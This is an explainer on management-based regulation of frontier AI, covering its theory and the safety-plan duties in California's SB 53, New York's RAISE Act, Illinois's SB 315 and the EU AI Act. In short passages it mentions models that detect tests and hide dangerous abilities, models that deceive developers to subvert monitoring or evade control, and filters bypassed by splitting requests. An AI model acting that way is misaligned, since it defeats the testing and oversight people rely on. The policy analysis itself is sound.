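# Management-based regulation of AI: laws that make developers write and follow their own safety plans

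## What is management-based regulation?

Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse the risks of its own operations, write a plan to control them and carry the plan out. The state decides which risks the plan must address but lets the firm choose how to control them. American regulators imposed rules of this kind on plants that handle dangerous chemicals in 1992 and on meat and poultry processors in 1996. Australia has used the approach for workplace safety, and Britain for its railways. In 2025 California applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), passing a law that makes the largest developers write, publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. The European Union's management-based duties for the most capable AI models began to apply the same year.

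Suppose a company has trained a new model that finds flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them. Its engineers suspect that the model could help an amateur break into a hospital network. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. A regulator who wants to prevent such an attack can write the rule in three different ways.

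A prescriptive rule names the safeguard that developers must use. For example, it might require every developer to run a filter that blocks requests for working attack code. The rule is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to check whether the filter is there. But if attackers learn to get past the filter by splitting one forbidden request into ten that look innocent, a developer still complies by running it.

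A regulator can also set a performance standard, which specifies a result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. For example, the standard could require that a model with its safeguards switched on fail a standard set of hacking exercises, whether the developer uses filtering, retraining or any other means. A performance standard is only as good as its test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can escape notice before release.

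A regulator who trusts neither her own list of safeguards nor the available tests can require the developer to write a safety plan. The developer must work out how its model could help an attacker, choose tests, commit to safeguards if the results are bad, and then follow the plan. A developer that releases the model without the promised safeguards breaks the law even if no attack follows.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, *Law & Society Review*, 2003) sorts the three types by when the state steps in. A firm plans, then acts, and its actions have outputs, some of them harmful. Prescriptive rules (which the article calls technology-based) govern the actions, performance standards govern the outputs, and management-based rules govern the planning. Under management-based rules, the regulator typically requires a plan to cover the hazards, the measures against them, ways to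 monitor and correct problems, staff training, and a method for judging whether the plan as a whole works.

Prescriptive rules and performance standards are both substantive standards, because the state decides what the firm must do or achieve. Real regimes mix these standards with duties to plan. The US Department of Agriculture makes meat processors write hazard plans and also sets limits for *Salmonella*. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules for AI but see room for a narrow prescriptive one, such as requiring a chatbot to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line.

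### Enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation

Management-based regulation overlaps with two older ideas, and writers often use the three names interchangeably. The stricter of the two older ideas is enforced self-regulation, which the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed as a way to control corporate crime. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, started from the view that no state could ever afford enough inspectors. Under his scheme, the government compels each company to write rules fitted to its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back as too lax, and citizens' groups may comment before it decides. The company then sets up its own independent inspection group, and government inspectors mostly audit that group. Breaking the approved rules is punishable by law.

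Braithwaite added a requirement that the head of compliance report to the agency whenever managers overruled the company's internal inspectors. Failing to report would be a crime. The agency also could not approve rules that fell below minimum standards set by the legislature.

His example was accounting. Many countries require "true and fair" accounts, a phrase so loose that an accused company can always find an expert to defend its books. Detailed national rules would not suit both a bank and a backyard business. If each company wrote its own specific accounting rules and an agency ratified them, a breach would be much easier to prove. Similarly, a prosecutor can more easily show that an AI developer skipped a test it had promised to run than that it was careless in general.

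A decade later, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, presented the scheme as a middle path between pure self-regulation and detailed government command. They also pointed out that a state can delegate any one of rule-writing, monitoring and punishment without delegating the others. They expected that firms would police themselves seriously only if the state kept the power to detect and punish breaches.

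Under meta-regulation, the state oversees the internal controls firms use to regulate themselves and leaves individual operations to the firms. In *Meta-regulation*, a chapter of her book *The Open Corporation*, Parker (2002) argued that the law should add a "triple loop" in which firms must evaluate their own self-regulation and report on it, so that agencies can judge whether workplaces are safer or the environment cleaner. The book covers more than planning. *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker, 2021) summarises it as describing a process in which a company commits itself to respond to a social or legal demand, acquires the skills to do so, and then builds that purpose into its routines. At each stage, regulators, unions or campaigners can push the company to go further.

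Writers use the terms for this kind of regulation loosely. Coglianese and Lazer treated enforced self-regulation as one of several earlier labels for much the same thing as management-based regulation, and Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, gives management-based regulation as another name for meta-regulation. *It runs in the family* (2010) places all three in a family called "process-oriented regulation". According to an introductory web page, *What is meta-regulation?*, the best-known sense of that term is a scheme in which the business submits its rules to the regulator for approval. This is close to what Braithwaite meant by enforced self-regulation.

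The practical difference is that in Braithwaite's model a public body must approve the content of the rules before they bind anyone. Management-based regulation may or may not include this step, and the term "meta-regulation" describes the state's role as overseer without specifying whether it approves the rules. If nobody approves the plan, a firm can write an undemanding one, follow it and stay within the law, unless the statute sets a minimum standard. California's AI law is management-based regulation with penalties for breaking the plan, but it lacks the advance approval that Braithwaite relied on to keep out weak rules.

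### Four separate duties

A law of this kind can require developers to write a safety plan, publish it, follow it, and submit it for approval or checking. Legislatures combine these four duties in different ways.

| Scheme | Write | Publish | Follow | Approval or checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals | Yes | No | No | A state-authorised planner certifies the plan |
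| US rule for meat and poultry plants | Yes | No, but inspectors may read it | Yes | Inspectors check afterwards |
| Braithwaite's 1982 proposal | Yes | Interested groups may comment | Yes | An agency approves in advance |
| California's 2025 AI law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No advance approval |

The Massachusetts law requires factories to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry them out. Its premise is that managers who have to look for reductions will find savings they want anyway. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This figure is self-reported and could include facilities that carried out only a small share of their projects, but it suggests that a requirement only to write a plan can change a firm's behaviour when its interests align with the public's.

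Where they diverge, the duty to follow matters, and it has an awkward side effect. Coglianese and Lazer show it with a small model. Before planning, a firm compares the cost of planning, *C*, with the payoff it expects from carrying out whatever the plan turns up, E(*M*). Say there is a 10 per cent chance of discovering a change that saves 1 million dollars. Then E(*M*) is 100,000 dollars, and the firm will plan of its own accord if planning costs less than that. Now let the state force firms to carry out what they discover, and add a 10 per cent chance of finding a measure that benefits only the public and costs the firm 2 million dollars. The expected payoff becomes

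0.1 × 1,000,000 − 0.1 × 2,000,000 = −100,000 dollars,

and the firm does better not to look. A duty to follow therefore needs a duty to write beside it, along with some way to tell whether the firm looked properly. The same incentive is easy to see in AI. A developer that must hold back a dangerous model has a reason to test it gently.

Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is also the hardest one, in which the firm would neither plan nor act unless it were forced to. The regulator then has to be able to judge both the quality of the planning and what happens on the factory floor.

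When a firm's plan is public, employees, customers and journalists can compare it with what the firm does, although they usually see much less of the firm's conduct than an inspector would. Massachusetts treats factories' plans as trade secrets, so neighbours cannot use them to put pressure on a factory.

A regulator may approve each plan before the firm uses it, keep plans on file without approving them, or read them only during an inspection or after an accident. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, Canada approved fish processors' hazard plans in advance and the United States did not. They attributed the difference mainly to a lack of money, which left the American agency with too few staff. Advance approval can catch a bad plan early, but it does not replace later inspections. A regulator can also leave some of the checking to third-party auditors, who are independent of the firm. However,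 the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a motive to be lenient.

Laws differ in how precisely they define the duty to write a plan. Massachusetts law requires a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that a plant's operating instructions must cover, from first start-up to equipment inspections. Vague wording leaves an inspector little to hold a firm to, but very detailed wording removes the freedom that management-based regulation is meant to give firms and makes the law more prescriptive.

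### What an AI safety plan contains

AI developers give their plans various names, such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". California law uses the term "frontier AI framework". The core of a plan is a set of conditional promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes documents in which a developer commits in advance to particular safety measures if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. The company with the hacking model would need to decide five things.

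A safety plan begins with categories of risk, and developers may leave risks outside those categories untested. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary text that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

For each category, the developer then sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before stronger precautions apply. For cyberattacks, a threshold might be the ability to guide an untrained person through a complete attack on a well-defended network. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model framework in 2025 with two levels. The "yellow line" is an early warning that more protection and oversight are needed, and crossing the "red line" can lead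 to restrictions on further development or release. Under the EU Code, developers should set at least one tier above what current models can do and estimate when they might reach it, so that the authorities have time to prepare.

Tests show whether a model has reached a threshold. The company might try its model out on a simulated corporate network, or hire specialists to try to get it to write attack code, which is known as red-teaming. A model can gain abilities both during and after training, so the Code provides for lighter tests at "trigger points", which a developer can define by the computing power used in training, the stage of development or the number of people with access.

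Each promise pairs a threshold with safeguards. Some safeguards limit what users can do with the model, such as filters, account monitoring, and release only to vetted customers. Others protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any filter. A developer can promise stronger safeguards at each higher threshold, and can promise to stop if it has no adequate ones.

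Test results are often ambiguous and delaying a release costs money, so it also matters who interprets the results and who can hold the model back. In the framework that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in December 2023, an internal safety group made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Braithwaite tried to solve the same problem with his compliance director, but he wanted every decision to overrule the director reported to the state.

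Coglianese and Crum propose that developers repeat a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting, because models and their uses change quickly. A plan written for last year's model may have no threshold for a capability that is new in this year's model.

### From voluntary documents to legal duties

AI developers first adopted these plans voluntarily. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Each company set its own thresholds and could change them, so little besides its reputation bound it to its plan.

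In May 2024, at an international summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, but no authority could enforce this pledge. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies made a separate pledge to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, and note that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

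Laws began to require this practice in 2025. The EU published its Code of Practice in July, and the binding duties it is based on began to apply in August. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September, and its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish and implement a safety framework.

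## What do California, New York and Illinois require of AI developers?

New York and Illinois adopted the thresholds, definitions and most of the duties in California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Long passages of the three statutes are identical. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

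### Who the California law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, added a chapter to the state's Business and Professions Code, starting at section 22757.10. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model can exceed the threshold after its original training run. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is counted across all companies under common control, so a small frontier laboratory owned by a technology giant counts as large.

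Only large frontier developers have to write a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents, and they must not make false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers.

The plan has to deal with catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of the following:

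- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information available in much the same form elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

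The company whose model can write attack code has a catastrophic risk to plan for if the model could break into hospital networks on its own and do enough damage. But if an amateur directs the attack and the model only supplies the code, then on a plain reading the cyberattack clause does not apply, regardless of the damage, because a human is in charge. Help to a human attacker counts only when the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. The company may cover amateur hackers in its plan anyway, but it is less clear that the state could enforce that promise, because the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

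### What the plan must describe

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. Most also appear in the voluntary plans: capability thresholds and the tests for them, the safeguards that follow, a review of both before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and internal governance. The developer must also describe how it draws on national and international standards and what leads it to update the plan. The tenth is catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

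"Approaches" is a weak word, because a developer could set its thresholds so high that no model will reach them for years, describe that approach accurately, and have a valid plan. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, acknowledges that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

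### The words that make a promise binding

The central duty is in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The company must therefore set up the procedures it describes ("implement") and follow them every time ("comply with"). Without these two requirements, a company could publish a plan and ignore it.

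Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty if, among other things, it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This makes a company's private document something close to a legal rule for that company.

The law gives developers a reason to write vague plans, because precise promises carry more legal risk. Suppose a plan promises that an outside team will spend ten days trying to extract attack code from every new model before release, and the company releases a model after only four days of testing. The attorney general can prove a breach with just the plan and the testing dates. But if the plan promises only "appropriate external testing", she has to persuade a court that four days were inappropriate, and the company will have its own experts to argue otherwise.

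The statute also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are carrying out and complying with their frameworks.

The ban on misleading the public exempts statements that were made in good faith *and* were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but reckless statement is still unlawful. The exception covers only statements. If a company sincerely and reasonably announces that it followed its plan when an engineer had skipped a test, it has a defence to the charge of misleading the public, but the text gives it no defence to the charge of breaking the plan.

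### Updates, model reports and internal use

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material", set a standard for the justification or require notice before the change.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework. Developers can put all this in the "system card" or "model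 card", the technical document they already tend to publish with a model.

A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model while it uses the model only internally, even though an unreleased model may be its most capable one. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version of the bill would have made the risk assessments public.

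Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No one has to approve the redactions, so readers have to rely on the company's description of what it removed.

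### Incidents and whistleblowers

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over the model, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Stealing a dangerous model's weights is therefore not a reportable incident until someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic. The Assembly committee lists this limit to actual harm among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

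A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured. This duty applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased. The public may never hear of an incident, because reports are confidential and, from January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals once a year.

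An outsider would struggle to discover that a company had skipped a promised test, so much depends on employees reporting it. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them, and an employee who sues over this and wins can recover attorney's fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

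Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, which leaves a notable gap because AI developers hire outside specialists to test their models by attacking them. Employees in other jobs must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

### Penalties and omissions

The penalty depends on severity, up to 1 million dollars per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a company that skips the same test on three models might face one penalty or three. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this clause.

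The chapter sets no minimum content for a plan beyond the ten headings. No official has to read or approve the plan, and no one has power under the chapter to stop a release, whatever the company's tests show. If a developer promises to hold back a model above a certain threshold and then releases it, the attorney general can seek a penalty afterwards, but without that promise there is no breach of the plan to pursue.

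Some of these limits were late compromises. The Assembly committee records that earlier versions of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, allowed penalties of up to $10 million, and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. They would also have let the attorney general use regulations to adjust which developers the law covers. Under the enacted version, California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature passes them.

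### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law closer to California's. It introduced the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026.

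| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; plan required above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds |
| Plan | Describe the approach to ten matters; publish and follow it | Describe "in detail" the handling of the same ten; publish and follow it | As in California |
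| Audit | None | None | Every year, by an independent third party |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state office for registration | Attorney general; a state agency for registration |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
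| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; plan and audit 1 January 2028 |

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a plan to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten matters. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, so she could challenge a plan for having too little detail, which would be harder to do in California. She still could not challenge a detailed plan on the grounds that the measures it describes are too weak.

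New York also sets up an office inside its Department of Financial Services to run the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the office and paying a share of its costs. The statement covers company names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the penalty for not filing is 1,000 dollars a day. This resembles a licence, except that the act does not require the office to judge whether a model is safe. The office can also make rules, and this power may prove more important. It can consider requiring more information from developers, including copies of their frameworks, whereas California's law names no regulator with such a power over the plan. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that New York's final act has no whistleblower protections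 of its own.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that California dropped. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", where it deviated and why. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit covers the act's section on plans, model reports and public statements, but not incident reporting or the treatment of whistleblowers. The auditor assesses compliance, so a developer that follows a weak plan can pass.

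Illinois protects the same safety staff as California. It also amended its general Whistleblower Act so that an employer may not retaliate against *any* employee who reports a violation of the new law in good faith. Developers must register each year with the state's emergency management agency, a requirement similar to New York's.

In California and New York, a developer can meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal scheme that the state has designated as equivalent. In Illinois, a designated federal scheme can replace the whole act, but only if it also requires equivalent independent audits.

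### When the Illinois duties begin

Under Illinois's act, developers' duties to write, publish and follow a plan and to hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Model reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries, registration, whistleblower protection and the ban on false statements all start when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) puts the start of "many" substantive obligations in 2028, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) names only the audit as an example of a delayed duty.

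In Illinois, the duty to have a plan starts in 2028, but the law gives no separate start date for the rule about publishing changes to a plan or the penalty for breaking one's own plan. Large developers will already have plans in 2027 because California requires them, so the Illinois attorney general could argue that both provisions apply to those plans immediately. The better reading is probably that both depend on the Illinois duty to have a plan and so start in 2028 too. Otherwise the delay would achieve little for companies that California already covers.

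### A change two weeks before release

Suppose a developer had $600 million in revenue in 2027 and has trained a model above the computing threshold. In its plan, it promises that only vetted customers may let the model act unsupervised on outside computer networks. On 1 March 2028, when all three laws apply in full, the company drops the vetting and decides to monitor every customer's account automatically instead. It releases a new model on 15 March.

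In California, replacing a safeguard like this is very likely a material modification. The company must publish the new plan and its justification by 31 March, 16 days after the release. On release day it must publish its transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments and the steps it took under the plan. The report must not suggest that vetting is still in place, because that would be a misleading statement about compliance. The company does not need anyone's permission for the change or have to tell the Office of Emergency Services about it.

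Suppose the company waits until 31 March to publish. On 15 March its website still shows the old promise, but unvetted customers already have the model. The attorney general could argue that the published plan was still in force and that the company broke it. The company could reply that the 30-day allowance only makes sense if a change can take effect before publication. The statute does not settle the point, so a careful company would publish the new plan before releasing the model.

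New York has the same 30-day rule and requires the same report on release day. The company must describe the new monitoring in detail, so the attorney general has stronger grounds to act if the replacement text is a single sentence. The company must also keep its registration current, but a new safeguard alone does not change the names, owners and contacts that the act requires it to list.

In Illinois, too, the company has until 31 March to publish the change and must issue a report on release day, with the risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Its auditor for the year must then check whether it published the change on time and followed its plan. If the company had made the same change in March 2027, Illinois would still have required the release-day report, but on the better reading the 30-day rule would not yet have applied and there would have been no audit. Even in 2028, the auditor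 may not examine the change until months after customers have started using the model, because the audit is annual.

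## What does the EU AI Act require of developers of the largest models?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of those models. Developers have this duty regardless of what they write in their safety plans, whereas the American state laws mainly hold developers to their own promises. The Act leaves the contents of the plans to the voluntary code of practice.

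### Article 55 and the computing threshold

Article 55 applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes specifically from these models' high-impact capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* has no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

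According to the law firm Steptoe, a model can enter this class in two ways. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model, sometimes after an alert from a panel of scientists. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it in Europe therefore has all the duties of Article 55, but none under California's law.

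According to the text in RGPD's *Article 55*, these developers must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which include attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

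Developers of models released before these duties began on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### From legal duties to a plan

Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough or mention a safety plan. The plan appears in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted. The chapter begins with a commitment to write a "Safety and Security Framework", put it into practice and keep it up to date.

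Much of the framework, including its thresholds, tests and safeguards, resembles the voluntary plans that companies already had. Developers must also state who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and whether anyone outside the company, including a government, has a say in whether to go ahead with a model.

The developer must finalise its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It must then give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, within five business days. The office should therefore have the framework about a week before release, but the developer does not have to wait for its approval.

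### Identifying and analysing risks

Every developer that follows the chapter must examine the four risks the code names, which include cyberattacks. It must also look for other risks, using past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. The company whose model writes attack code might describe an amateur using it to shut down a hospital's network. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover this scenario because a human directs the attack, but it belongs in an EU risk assessment.

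The company next gathers evidence on how likely the scenario is. Some comes from outside the model, such as from research papers, expert interviews and records of earlier attacks. The rest comes from testing the model, which must include open-ended exploration because a fixed list of questions cannot reveal an ability that nobody thought to ask about. Finally, the company estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may express the estimate as a number or as a word such as "moderate", so officials may find it hard to compare different developers' estimates.

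Analysis continues after release, when the developer must normally give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators who can use only the protected version may see the model refuse a request and learn little about what it could do if someone bypassed the safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and usually cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It does not have to provide this access if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model.

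### Who decides which risks are acceptable

Under the code, the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. It divides each of the four named risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It must explain how it uses the tiers to make that decision and why this method works.

The company must also apply a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and attackers can defeat safeguards. Suppose its highest tier begins when a model completes 50 per cent of a set of simulated network attacks, and its model completes 45 per cent. Slightly better instructions might add 5 points, so a company with a sensible margin would act as if the model had reached the tier. But the code does not set the size of the margin, so a less careful company could argue for a smaller one.

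If the developer finds the risks unacceptable, it may not continue developing, selling or using the model as before. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary keep the model off the market or recall it. California's law has no such rule. The EU rule depends on criteria the developer wrote, however, so a developer that sets its risk tiers too high can sincerely conclude that a dangerous model is acceptable. The AI Office can then challenge the developer's reasoning, because Article 55 requires mitigation wherever the developer set its tiers.

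### Safeguards and the report on each model

Samwald and colleagues give examples of safeguards but let the developer choose which to use. The chosen safeguards must withstand attempts to trick or retrain the model. A filter that attackers can beat by splitting one request into ten might satisfy a prescriptive rule but would probably fail this requirement.

The chapter is more specific about security. Developers must name the kinds of attacker they intend to keep out, including insiders, and adopt the protective measures it lists or substitutes that achieve the same objectives. The commitment does not cover a model less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little from it.

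Before release, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes all test results relevant to understanding the risks and any available reports from outside evaluators. For each relevant test, the developer must add at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and supply more if the office asks. Officials can use the samples to check whether the company has interpreted its results fairly. For example, the samples might show that a model scored low on a hacking test because a tool was broken.

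### Updates and incidents

A developer must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework no longer works or that staff are not following it. In each assessment, it must check whether its measures suit the models it expects to have over the next year, and record each departure from the framework and the reason for it. If more departures seem likely, it must plan how to prevent them. Every new version of the framework comes with a log of what changed and why.

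A serious incident can trigger an early reassessment, as can a near miss, even one involving a similar model rather than the developer's own. The code also requires developers to start keeping records before anything goes wrong. Samwald and colleagues reason that the relevant information is often scattered around a company and may have been overwritten by the time the company learns of an incident. To encourage reporting, they add that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

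### What signing the code does

A developer that signs the code can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. But Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had breached Article 55.

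In September 2026 the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the 21 are too small for the Safety and Security chapter to matter to them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter and must prove in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

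Companies that do not sign the code have the same legal duties. Under the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, they must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. A non-signatory could write a different kind of plan, or perhaps rely on other evidence that it has controlled the risks, but it must justify its method without relying on the code. Following a future European technical standard would put developers in a stronger legal position than following the code does, because the Act presumes that a firm that meets such a standard also meets the duties the standard covers.

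### What the AI Office can do

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year, until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to correct problems or reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of 10 billion euros could owe up to 300 million euros, while California's maximum is 1 million dollars per violation. The AI Act itself, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), also lets the Commission fine a developer that gives misleading answers, refuses access or ignores an order.

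The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials evaluating a model to request access to its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. They can make the developer switch off logs that would show what they tested, so that it can't tailor its answers to their questions. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, but must consider any contracts they had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months.

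If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. A developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding by a formal decision. This could make a promise from a safety plan enforceable, much as Braithwaite wanted an agency to ratify company rules.

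In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety and the evidence at first sight shows a breach. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

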